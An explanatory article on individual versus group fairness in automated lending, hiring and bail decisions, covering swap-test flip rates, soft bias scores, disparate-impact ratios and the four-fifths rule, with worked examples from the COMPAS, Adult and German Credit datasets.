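# Individual versus group fairness: why per-person discrimination tests and disparate-impact ratios can disagree

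## Two questions about one model

Individual fairness and group fairness are two standards for judging whether an automated decision system discriminates. Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial, and a model trained on past human decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them. To test individual fairness, an auditor can change only the sex or race on one person's record and see whether the decision changes. To test group fairness, the auditor can compare how often men and women get the decision they want. Researchers use both checks widely, often on the same model.

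### Scores, thresholds and notation

A bank's model reads each loan application and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the bank approves every application whose score reaches a threshold. The bank's choice of threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a well-known set of German loan records, includes a table that makes approving a bad customer five times as costly as turning away a good one. If the score is an accurate probability p that the customer will repay, approving costs 5(1 − p) on average and refusing costs p, so the bank should approve only when p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 0.5, and more people would get loans on the same scores.

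The threshold also affects how large a disparity looks. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the method paper for an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not go on to reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, about twice the 23% of white defendants who did. When ProPublica used the same scores but counted only "high" as an adverse rating, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive it wrongly.

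*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) splits a record into two parts. The protected attribute, d, is a trait such as sex, race or age that should not affect the decision, and x is everything else. In the simplest case d has two values, with d = 1 for the privileged group and d = 0 for the unprivileged group, which an auditor suspects is at a disadvantage. The model's decision, ŷ(x, d), is 1 for the favourable outcome and 0 otherwise, and it is based on a score, ŷ_S(x, d). So if d is sex and men are the privileged group, ŷ(x, 1) and ŷ(x, 0) are the decisions on the same application with the applicant recorded as a man and as a woman.

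The favourable outcome is the one that the person affected by the decision would want. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit for measuring bias, gives getting a loan, being hired and not being arrested as examples. Which group is privileged also depends on the decision. Researchers usually code men as privileged when the outcome is income or credit, but they usually code women as privileged in the COMPAS data, as *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) does.

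### The two questions

The individual question is whether the model would have decided differently about a person if only their protected attribute, d, had changed. To answer it, the auditor compares ŷ(x, 1) with ŷ(x, 0) for a single x. The group question is whether the two groups receive the favourable outcome at similar rates. For this, the auditor keeps each person's actual x and d and compares the share of each group that receives a 1.

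*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) illustrates both questions with an imaginary bank whose software reads an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested loan amount. The software fails on the individual question if the bank grants one of two applications that differ only in race and refuses the other. The group question compares approval rates, so if 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of those over 40 do, the gap is ten percentage points, whatever the reason for it.

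ProPublica's published counts are enough to answer the group question for COMPAS, if a low score is treated as the favourable outcome. Of 3,696 black defendants, 1,522 (41%) had a low score, compared with 1,600 of 2,454 white defendants (65%). The counts are not enough to answer the individual question, because they don't show what score the same defendant would have received with a different race on file.

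An auditor can answer both questions about a model without seeing inside it, if the model accepts queries. Galhotra and colleagues treat software as a black box that turns inputs into an output, and their testing tool, Themis, generates its own input records. The auditor also does not need to know the correct decision in any case. The individual question only requires checking whether two outputs that should match differ, and the group question only requires counting outputs. Black-box testing matters because the company that deploys a model has often bought it from someone else. Lohia and colleagues expect such companies to have little access to the model's internals. They add that each query may cost money, which becomes a burden when the protected attribute has many values to try.

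The two questions require different materials, though. For the group question, the auditor needs a realistic pool of applicants, since the rates depend on who applies, but can use a list of past decisions instead of a live model. For the individual question, any plausible record will do, real or invented, but someone must be able to submit the altered version to the model. The model must also receive d as an input, because otherwise the two queries are identical and so are the answers.

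### Two families of measures

"Group fairness" and "individual fairness" each cover several measures, and measures of the same kind can give conflicting results. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes the main ones. The oldest group measures in machine learning compare the share of each group that receives the favourable outcome. Others compare error rates, such as how often the model wrongly marks a good borrower as bad. Others compare calibration, which means checking whether about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have good outcomes in each group.

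COMPAS became famous because two group measures gave conflicting results. It looks lopsided by the error rates above, 45% and 23%. But among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so by that measure the tool treats the races almost alike. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, used different measures from ProPublica's and defended its scores as unbiased (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). That dispute is about which group measure to use, and is separate from the disagreement between individual and group tests.

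Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made the founding proposal for individual fairness in 2012, which was that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar decisions. Applying it requires a measure of how similar any two applicants are, and Binns reports that the lack of an accepted way to get one has limited the idea's use in practice. A later version requires only that the model never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one, but this still requires knowing who is more qualified.

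The swap test scores the same record with d = 0 and with d = 1. It counts two records as similar only if they match in everything except d, so nobody has to define a distance measure. But it misses other kinds of arbitrariness. A model could approve one applicant and refuse another with nearly the same income and savings, and the swap test would not detect this if sex or race played no part in the decisions.

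The per-person test is usually paired with a group measure, the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the unprivileged group's rate of favourable outcomes by the privileged group's. Lohia and colleagues use this pair and present each measure as one definition among several, which is easy to forget when a software report prints a single number under the heading "individual bias". The disagreement discussed here is between these two measures, and a result about them need not hold for error rates or for Dwork's distance-based standard.

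### The three datasets behind most of the evidence

Experiments on these measures have relied heavily on three public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also found that these three were used most often, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still includes them among its benchmarks.

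| Dataset | Records | Favourable outcome | Usual protected attributes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842, or 45,222 without incomplete records | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race | US census survey, 1994 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good credit risk | Age, sex | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 |
| COMPAS | About 6,170 or 7,214, depending on the filtering | No new arrest within two years | Race, sex | Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 |

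Each row in Adult is a person who answered a survey, and the dataset contains no decisions by anybody. The "favourable outcome" is earning more than $50,000 a year, which about 24% did according to the *uci census codebook*. Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Retiring Adult* that in 1994 the $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of American incomes overall, but at the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. Because only about one woman in nine earned more than that, a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard logistic regression is indeed more accurate on the women in Adult (92.7%) than on everyone together (85%). Ding and colleagues then rebuilt the data with the original incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, which substantially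 changed the gap between groups in favourable predictions. Any group disparity that a researcher measures on Adult therefore depends partly on the threshold its makers chose.

German Credit comes from real lending, but everyone in it had already been granted a loan, and the sample includes far more bad debts (300 out of 1,000) than the bank would have seen. Its worst flaw is that it records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status. In the original documentation, one code in that column meant a woman who was divorced, separated or married. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected release, *South German Credit* (2019), lists single men under the same code, so the sex of people with that code can't be recovered.

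This damages both tests. Swapping sex in German Credit changes a code that also stands for marital status, and comparing men with women puts an unknown number of people in the wrong group. Fabris and colleagues list many papers that did so anyway, some after the correction was public, and advise treating such results as noisy at best. Age is a safer choice. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, compares borrowers aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older.

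Most papers that report results "on COMPAS" tested a new model trained on ProPublica's file to predict who would reoffend, as Lohia and colleagues did, rather than Northpointe's software. The file records new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so the label itself may be biased by race. ProPublica also matched court records to scores by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75% of them.

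Barenstein found a larger mistake. ProPublica meant to exclude anyone it could not follow for two years, but it applied that rule only to people who had not reoffended. The file therefore contains 998 extra reoffenders, and its two-year reoffending rate is 45.1% instead of about 36.2%. Barenstein found that removing the extra cases hardly changes the error rates, but it raises the overall rate of favourable outcomes (no new arrest), which the group question depends on, from 55% to 64%.

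These flaws matter very little for showing that a swap test and a ratio can diverge, but they matter a lot for estimating the size of an effect. The possible divergence follows from the definitions of the two tests, so a flawed dataset can demonstrate it as well as a clean one. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven bias-reduction methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from 44 datasets. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one combination to the next, and none was best throughout. A finding that a method improves fairness by a certain number of points on Adult is therefore weak evidence about a bank's loan book today.

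### Passing one test and failing the other

A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose Galhotra and colleagues' imaginary bank decides on income and savings alone. Changing an applicant's age never changes the decision, so the model passes the swap test for age. But older people have more savings on average, so the bank lends to a larger share of them. The reverse also happens. Galhotra and colleagues reimplemented a decision-tree method from earlier research, trained it on Adult to avoid discriminating by sex, and tested the result with Themis. On randomly generated records, the rates of favourable decisions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing the recorded sex changed the decision in 11.27% of cases.

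## The swap test, the soft bias score and their averages

The 11.27% that Galhotra and colleagues measured for the decision tree is an average of yes-or-no results, one for each record. Lohia and colleagues, who work at IBM, write the result for person i as

b_i = 1 if ŷ(x_i, 0) ≠ ŷ(x_i, 1), and b_i = 0 otherwise.

So b_i is 1 if the decision flips, meaning that the swap changes it. The person's real value of d doesn't matter, because the test compares the same two outputs either way. The direction of the flip doesn't matter either. A woman has b_i = 1 if the bank would refuse her as a woman and approve her as a man, or the reverse.

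Most models produce a score before a decision, so Lohia and colleagues also define a soft version:

b_S,i = ŷ_S(x_i, 1) − ŷ_S(x_i, 0).

A person's soft bias score is their score when recorded as privileged minus their score when recorded as unprivileged. An applicant who scores 0.62 as a man and 0.55 as a woman has a soft bias score of 0.07. A negative value means the model gives the person a better score as a member of the unprivileged group.

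To describe a whole model, Lohia and colleagues take the plain average of b_i over the people in their test data. This average is the flip rate, so 30 flips among 200 people give 0.15. Lohia and colleagues leave the soft scores out of this average and use them to choose whose decisions to correct first.

### Finding a flip and counting flips

The idea of averaging swap results comes from Themis. Its "causal discrimination score" is the fraction of inputs for which changing only the chosen characteristics can change the output. For one characteristic with two values, this is the average of b_i over every possible input, including inputs that describe no real person. Galhotra and colleagues point out that nobody can compute it exactly for a nontrivial system, because that would mean running the system on every input. Du and Chen (2025) report in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* that their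 eight datasets have between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible records each.

Themis therefore estimates the score from random records. It keeps track of the share p that has flipped among the r records tried so far, and it stops when

z √(p(1 − p)/r)

falls below the margin of error that the user asked for, where z depends on the confidence level (2.58 for 99%). With a flip rate near 11% and a margin of five percentage points, this takes about 260 records. The size of the input space isn't in the formula, so 260 records are as good for four quadrillion possible inputs as for nine million. The formula does work badly when flips are rare, though. If no record has flipped yet, p is 0 and the estimated error is also 0, and only a preset minimum number of samples prevents Themis from stopping immediately.

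Later tools search for flips more efficiently. Aequitas, introduced in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018), also begins with random records. If 1% of inputs flip, 100 random tries have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance. Aequitas then searches around each flip it has found by moving one unprotected feature up or down by 1. This works because most models respond smoothly to small changes, so if changing the recorded sex matters for one applicant, it probably matters for someone almost identical.

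*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2019) adapts symbolic execution, a method for testing ordinary programs. The tester runs the program on one input and notes each condition on the path it takes, such as "income above 30,000". The tester then reverses one condition and has a constraint solver produce an input that satisfies the new list, which sends the program down a different path. A neural network has no such readable conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues fit a small decision tree that imitates the model near one input and use the tree's conditions instead. When they find a flip, they reverse the tree's low-confidence conditions to stay near that input. Otherwise, they reverse its high-confidence conditions to reach a different part of the input space.

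They compared this search with Themis on logistic regression models for 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. On average, 30.3% of the records the search generated flipped, compared with 6.4% for Themis. For sex in the Adult data, the search produced 462 flips from 1,000 records and Themis produced 1 from 990.

Both numbers describe the same model, but only the one from Themis estimates a flip rate. The 462 measures how well the search finds flips, and reporting that the model treats 46% of people differently by sex would be a bad mistake. Lohia and colleagues distinguish finding out whether a model has any cases of individual bias from finding out the status of every person in a sample. A single flip is enough for the first task, while the second requires testing everyone, or at least a random sample if the auditor only wants the rate.

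Much of the literature has pursued the first task. Du and Chen aim to find as many flipping records as possible, and their method found more than existing generators in 93% of 1,296 comparisons. They use a looser definition, in which the two records in a pair differ in the protected attribute and in the one other feature most closely tied to it causally, so some of their hits would not be flips in Lohia and colleagues' sense. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that methods which generate such cases typically report that the cases exist but do not measure the statistical significance of group-level disparities.

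Searching can reveal flips but can't establish that a model has none. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) make this point about discrimination in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, adapting a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. For instance, Agarwal and colleagues ran Themis on a model trained on bank marketing data and found no flips by age in 999 random records, but a flip rate of up to about 0.3% would still be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

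Ruling out flips requires a proof, and Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, provide a tool that produces one for part of the input space. It takes a range of applicants and calculates bounds on the network's output, first with all of them recorded as women and then with all recorded as men. If both sets of bounds lie on the same side of the threshold, nobody in the range can flip. If not, the tool splits the range and tries again. The paper illustrates this with a toy hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and years of experience from 0 to 5. There are 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs that differ only in sex. The tool proves that the 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5 cannot flip, and then proves the same for the six pairs with a score of 3.

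An earlier tool, Fairify, was tested on a network trained on German Credit, with age as the protected attribute. It found 194 flips among more than 435 trillion possible inputs and proved that about 3% of inputs could not flip. On the same network, Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, found 25,963 flips and raised the proven share to 58.44%. The remaining 41.55% is undecided, and the known flips are a tiny fraction of all inputs, so the true flip rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 40%. On another German Credit network, Fairify found no flips in 30 minutes, while FairQuant found nine and proved that 99.80% of inputs could not flip.

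### Attributes with many values

If d has two values, a full test takes one query per person beyond the one the bank has already made. More values mean more queries, and people whose decision never changes require the most, because the auditor has to try every value before concluding that b_i = 0. For everyone else, the auditor can stop at the first value that changes the decision, as both Themis and the tool by Agarwal and colleagues do.

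Testing several attributes together multiplies the number of combinations. Akash and colleagues test a neural network trained on the Adult dataset with 90 combinations of protected attributes. A full check of 10,000 people would take 890,000 extra queries, compared with 10,000 for a single two-valued attribute. To reduce the number of queries, Lohia and colleagues test a small batch of people and train a simple second model to predict which of the others are likely to face bias.

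Testing more attributes also changes what the result means. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal discrimination score can never fall when the tester adds a characteristic, because every change that was possible before is still possible. The decision tree that scored about 11% for sex scored 77.2% for sex, race and marital status together. Flip rates are comparable only if the auditors tried the same attributes and values.

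A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how much the scores vary across the 90 versions of a record. Akash and colleagues divide the scores into bands and count how many bands the versions of one record fall into. For the Adult network, the versions of each of the worst records they found fell into 19 bands. Only about 4 of the 2,245 flipping records were that bad, but b_i is 1 for all 2,245.

The soft bias score doesn't extend directly to this case, because it needs exactly one privileged and one unprivileged version. One substitute is the highest score minus the lowest. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) uses this range when putting many different people's names into the same sentence.

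### Large score changes without a flip, and small ones with a flip

Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. One woman scores 0.48 as recorded and would score 0.52 as a man. Her soft bias score is 0.04, but the swap changes the bank's decision from rejection to approval. Another woman scores 0.60 and would score 0.95 as a man. Her soft bias score is 0.35, but she gets the loan either way, so b_i = 0.

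If the bank uses the score only to approve or refuse loans, the second woman has lost nothing from the larger difference. If it also uses the score to set the interest rate or credit limit, she may pay more interest or be able to borrow less for years, and the swap test on approvals would not detect it. The first woman's difference of 0.04 is a tiny change in the model's output, but it was enough for the bank to refuse her the loan.

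The threshold determines which score differences become flips. In a test by Prabhakaran and colleagues, a model that rates toxicity gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90, and the same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. A moderator who removes everything above 0.5 would remove all four sentences, while one who removes everything above 0.85 would remove only the one about Timberlake.

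Prabhakaran and colleagues then replaced a pronoun with the names of controversial public figures in 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources. They measured label changes as a share of the comments that the model flagged before or after the replacement, and got between 10% and 40% depending on the threshold. The average of b_i over the same comments would be lower, because it would also include the comments that the model never flags and count them as non-flips.

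Udeshi and colleagues use a rule between the hard and soft versions. They flag a record if its two outputs differ by more than a cut-off chosen by the user. With a cut-off of 0.1 on the scores, they would flag the woman with 0.60 and 0.95 and pass the woman with 0.48 and 0.52. The swap test would pass the first woman and flag the second.

### Who flips in a logistic model

For logistic regression it is possible to work out exactly who flips. The model adds up the features with weights and converts the sum into a probability. Let w·x be the weighted sum of everything except the protected attribute, including any constant term, and let α be the weight on d. The score is

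ŷ_S(x, d) = σ(w·x + αd), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose that α is above 0 and the threshold is 0.5. Since σ(z) is at least 0.5 exactly when z is at least 0, the model approves a person recorded as unprivileged if w·x ≥ 0. It approves the same person recorded as privileged if w·x + α ≥ 0, which is the same as w·x ≥ −α. The two decisions differ exactly when

−α ≤ w·x < 0.

The people who flip are therefore those whose other features leave them short of approval by no more than α. They all flip from refusal as unprivileged to approval as privileged. The soft bias score, σ(w·x + α) − σ(w·x), is how much a person's score rises when they are recorded as privileged. It is positive for everybody because σ always increases. If α is below 0, the same argument applies with the groups reversed.

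Take α = 0.5 and three applicants:

| w·x | Score with d = 0 | Score with d = 1 | Soft bias score | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 | No |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.12 | No |

In one sense the model treats all three alike, because recording any of them as privileged multiplies their odds of approval by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Their soft bias scores still differ because σ is steepest in the middle and flat at the ends. In a plain logistic model, ranking people by soft bias score therefore ranks them by how close they are to the middle of the curve, which may not show who suffered the most bias.

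The soft bias score is highest at w·x = −α/2. At a threshold of 0.5, this is also the centre of the band where people flip, so the people who flip have the largest soft bias scores. At other thresholds, the hard and soft measures no longer pick out the same people. The German Credit cost table gives a threshold of 5/6, which moves the band to 1.11 ≤ w·x < 1.61. People in that band have soft bias scores of about 0.06 to 0.08, while people near w·x = −0.25 have scores of 0.12 and don't flip.

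The two women's scores in the earlier example (0.48 and 0.52, 0.60 and 0.95) could not both come from one plain logistic model, because the first pair implies an α of 0.16 and the second an α of 2.54. A model that produced both pairs must respond to sex much more strongly for some applicants than for others.

The flip rate is the share of people who fall inside the band, so it depends on the applicants as well as the model. A larger α widens the band, but the flip rate can be close to zero even with a substantial α if nearly every applicant is far above the threshold. The same model could have a much higher flip rate at a branch whose applicants are mostly borderline.

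### Models that flip people both ways

Flips can go both ways in a model that lets the protected attribute interact with other features, because neither group's rule has to be more generous for everyone. Suppose a decision tree for loans splits on sex first, then approves men with incomes above 30,000 and women with savings above 10,000. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 5,000 would get the loan only as a man, while one with an income of 20,000 and savings of 15,000 would get it only as a woman.

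A logistic model can do the same if it includes a product term. Let m be 1 for married applicants and 0 for others, and let the score be σ(w·x + αd + γdm). The effect of d is then α for unmarried applicants and α + γ for married ones. If α = 0.5 and γ = −1, being recorded as privileged raises every unmarried applicant's score and lowers every married applicant's score. Neural networks can learn interactions like this without anyone specifying them.

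There is some evidence that the size of age's effect on a model's predictions varies between people. Du and Chen plotted the predictions of a neural network trained on Adult and found that age interacted strongly with marital status, whereas the effect of education was nearly the same at every age. For a network trained on German Credit, age interacted with different features. Flips in both directions also require the effect to change sign.

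This affects how to read some published flip rates. Lohia and colleagues chart their results for logistic regression. If those regressions had no product terms, all the flips in any one trained model went the same way, so it did not matter that the average of b_i leaves out the sign. They report similar results for random forests, which combine many trees, and for those models the same average could include flips in opposite directions.

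### Which average to report

After running the swap test, an auditor still has to decide how to average the results. An invented example has six applicants, three women and three men, with a threshold of 0.5 and women as the unprivileged group.

| Applicant | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Soft bias score | Gets the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.04 | Only as a man |
| Beth | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | Either way |
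| Carla | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 | Only as a woman |
| Dan | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 | Only as a woman |
| Eric | 0.30 | 0.36 | +0.06 | Neither way |
| Frank | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 | Either way |

The table below shows the averages. The last row is the share of people who would get the loan only as a man minus the share who would get it only as a woman.

| Average | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
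| Signed soft bias score | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Absolute soft bias score | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Flip rate | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Signed flips | 0 | −33% | −17% |

The signed soft average for everyone is zero, even though half of the model's decisions depend on sex. The average for the women alone is +0.08, but it is positive only because of Beth, who gets the loan either way. Ana and Carla, the two women whose decisions flip, have an average of −0.055. The women's average is therefore weak evidence that the model is denying women loans because of their sex.

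The absolute average keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling, and its value of 0.15 shows that scores change a good deal when sex is swapped. It doesn't show which sex the changes favour, and it includes Beth, Eric and Frank, whose decisions stay the same after the swap.

The flip rate counts only changed decisions, which is probably what most people have in mind when they ask about discrimination in loans. It gives Ana's difference of 0.04 the same weight as Dan's 0.25. It also has no sign, so an auditor who knew only that the rate for women was 67% could easily assume that two women had lost a loan because of their sex, when one had lost a loan and the other had gained one.

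The signed count for women, or net flip rate, is the share of unprivileged people who would gain from the swap minus the share who would lose. Here it is zero, because Ana would gain a loan and Carla would lose one. These women would get no more loans in total if the model scored them as men, but the zero doesn't show that Ana is denied a loan she would get as a man.

The choice of group can matter as much as the choice of formula. When groups differ in size, an average over everyone mostly reflects the larger group. Lohia and colleagues calculate their flip rate over the whole test sample, but they calculate the soft bias scores that guide their corrections only for the unprivileged group. In this example, the signed soft average has opposite signs for women and men, so reporting one number without naming the group is nearly useless.

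An absolute measure also appears in Lohia (2021), in *Priority-based Post-processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness*. The "unfairness quotient" in that paper, which despite its name is a difference, is

|ĉ(x, d′) − ĉ(x, d)|,

where d′ is the swapped value and ĉ is the model's output after sorting into bands. Lohia ranks people by this number in order to correct the largest first. The main application is electricity pricing for Irish customers, in which each price band covers one standard deviation of predicted consumption. With only two possible outcomes the quotient is just b_i, so it can't rank one flip above another. With more bands it measures how many of them the swap moves a person across.

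The bands bring back the threshold problem. Lohia reports a mean consumption of 32.24 and a variance of 94.67, which would put one band between 32.24 and about 41.97. A swap that moves a household's prediction from 32 to 33 crosses a band edge and gives a quotient of 1, while one that moves it from 33 to 41 stays within the band and gives 0. The absolute value also removes the direction of the change, so a household that the swap would make better off can get the same priority as one it would make worse off.

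The remaining choice is whether to calculate the score over real people or all possible inputs. Galhotra and colleagues allow both, and call a score "apparent" when it is calculated on a chosen population, such as a bank's actual customers. The two can give very different results. With their search switched off, Agarwal and colleagues compared records from the training data with randomly generated ones, and the real records flipped more often in all four comparisons. For sex in a modified version of Adult, 20 of 500 real records flipped, compared with 5 of 500 random ones. For gender in car rental data, the numbers were 394 and 190 out of 500.

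The flip rate over all possible inputs can also be higher than the rate among actual applicants. In Kim and colleagues' toy hiring network, flips occur only for applicants with an interview score of 1 or 2. A company that used the network only for people who scored 3 or more would never see a flip, even though the rate over all possible inputs is above zero. An auditor who wants to know what happened to last year's applicants should run the test on those applicants. Someone testing a model before release, without knowing who will apply, has a better reason to cover the whole input space, but should not describe the result as a share of people.

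### Models that never receive the attribute

A group-blind model does not receive d when it decides, so ŷ(x, 1) and ŷ(x, 0) both equal ŷ(x). Every b_i and every soft bias score is therefore 0, and so are all the averages above, for any group and any population. This follows from the definition alone. In the logistic model, group-blindness means α = 0, so the band −α ≤ w·x < 0 is empty for any weights w.

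A bank can therefore get a perfect result on the swap test by deleting the protected attribute's column and retraining the model. The test does not measure the effect of the other columns. Udeshi and colleagues warn that where ethnic groups live in particular parts of a city, a lender's model can use an applicant's location as a proxy for ethnicity. Changing only the ethnicity field would not reveal this.

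A flip rate of zero doesn't show that a model is group-blind, because the model may use d to change scores without moving any of the tested people across the threshold, as with Beth. At least one soft bias score would then be nonzero. If they are all zero, the model ignores d for the people tested, but it may still use d for others.

Some researchers avoid the automatic zero by changing more than d. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also adjust features that depend on the protected attribute, such as "husband" when they change a man's record to a woman's. One example is a small hiring program that uses only an applicant's college rank and years of experience. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank, and a higher number is worse. When they changed the ethnicity of 30,000 simulated applicants and adjusted the college rank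 to match, the hiring decision changed for 2,250 of them, or 7.5%. The swap test as Lohia and colleagues define it would produce no flips among the same applicants, because ethnicity is not an input to the program.

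## The disparate-impact ratio and the four-fifths threshold

A bank that deletes the sex column from its loan data gets a flip rate of zero, but it may still approve far fewer women than men. The disparate-impact ratio measures that difference by dividing the unprivileged group's selection rate by the privileged group's:

DI = P(ŷ = 1 | d = 0) / P(ŷ = 1 | d = 1).

Here P(ŷ = 1 | d = 0) is the share of the unprivileged group that receives the favourable outcome. Four counts are enough to calculate the ratio. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, with a low score as the favourable outcome, the ratio is (1,522/3,696) ÷ (1,600/2,454) = 0.412 ÷ 0.652, or 0.63, so black defendants were 63% as likely as white defendants to get a low score. The parity gap, the difference between the two rates, is 24 percentage points.

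### The two-sided test and the 1978 guideline

A ratio of 1 means both groups have the same selection rate. Lohia and colleagues report disparate impact if the ratio is below 1 − ε or above 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the tolerance. The usual ε is 0.2, which gives a passing range of 0.8 to 1.25. The upper limit is the reciprocal of the lower one, so an auditor gets the same verdict whichever group they code as privileged. For example, selection rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 0.8 or 1.25, depending on which rate is divided by the other.

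Some researchers check only the lower limit. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) requires the ratio to be at least 1 − ε. If an auditor coded men as privileged, a bank that approved 40% of men and 80% of women would have a ratio of 2 and pass.

The figure of 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US federal agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines explain when an employer has to justify a hiring test. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 2024).

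This wording is one-sided, since no group's rate can exceed the highest. It also doesn't name a privileged group, so with two groups it flags the same cases as the two-sided test. With three or more, the results can differ. Suppose an employer hires 70% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants. An auditor who codes white applicants as privileged and compares black applicants with them gets 0.90, which passes. An auditor who combines equal numbers of Asian and black applicants into a "non-white" group gets 57.5% against 50%, or 1.15, which also passes. Under the Guidelines, an auditor compares each group with Asian applicants, whose rate is highest, and gets 0.64 for black applicants and 0.71 for white applicants, which both fail. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives a formula for this version, which divides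 every group's rate by the highest rate and reports the smallest result, here 0.64.

### Exceptions in the guideline

The Guidelines do not make 0.8 decisive. Under the EEOC text, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions "have discouraged applicants disproportionately on grounds of race, sex, or ethnic group". A larger difference might not count if it is based on "small numbers" and is "not statistically significant", or if special recruiting has made the minority or female candidates "atypical of the normal pool of applicants from that group".

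The exceptions about recruiting matter because the ratio depends on who applies. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and an employer hires 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The ratio is 0.90. A recruitment drive then attracts 50 more women, and the employer hires 10 of them. The women's selection rate falls to 55 out of 150, or 37%, and the ratio falls to 0.73, even though the employer has hired more women and has not changed its standards. Discouraging applicants can have the opposite effect. If 40 of the original 100 women, all of whom the employer would have rejected, had been discouraged from applying, the women's rate would have been 75% instead of 45%.

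The agencies also usually look at the whole hiring process before its parts. When candidates must pass one stage to reach the next, the overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage. A CV screen with a ratio of 0.85 and an interview round with a ratio of 0.90 give 0.77 overall, so the process fails although both stages pass. If the CV screen has a ratio of 0.70 and a later stage has a ratio of 1.2, the overall ratio is 0.84, so the process passes although the screen fails. An audit of a screening model can therefore give a different result from an audit of the hiring process that uses it.

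The Guidelines may not remain in effect much longer. The federal personnel office (OPM, 2026) has removed references to them from its regulations after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has proposed rescinding them.

### How the rule entered computer science

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) restates the four-fifths rule as a property of a dataset. It defines a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority group's rate of positive outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority group's. The definition works for any two groups and any yes-or-no outcome, so researchers can apply it to loans or bail as easily as to hiring.

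Feldman and colleagues knew they were simplifying. They note that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their definition ignores statistical significance.

Their main result connects the ratio to how well someone could guess a person's group. Let r₀ be the share of women a bank approves and r₁ the share of men. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that everyone the bank approved is a man and everyone it refused is a woman. This guess is wrong for a share r₀ of the women and a share 1 − r₁ of the men. The average of the two error rates, called the balanced error rate, is

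(1 + r₀ − r₁)/2.

If the ratio is exactly 0.8, then r₁ = 1.25r₀ and the balanced error rate is 1/2 − r₀/8, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss. For a given r₀, a lower ratio makes the guess more accurate.

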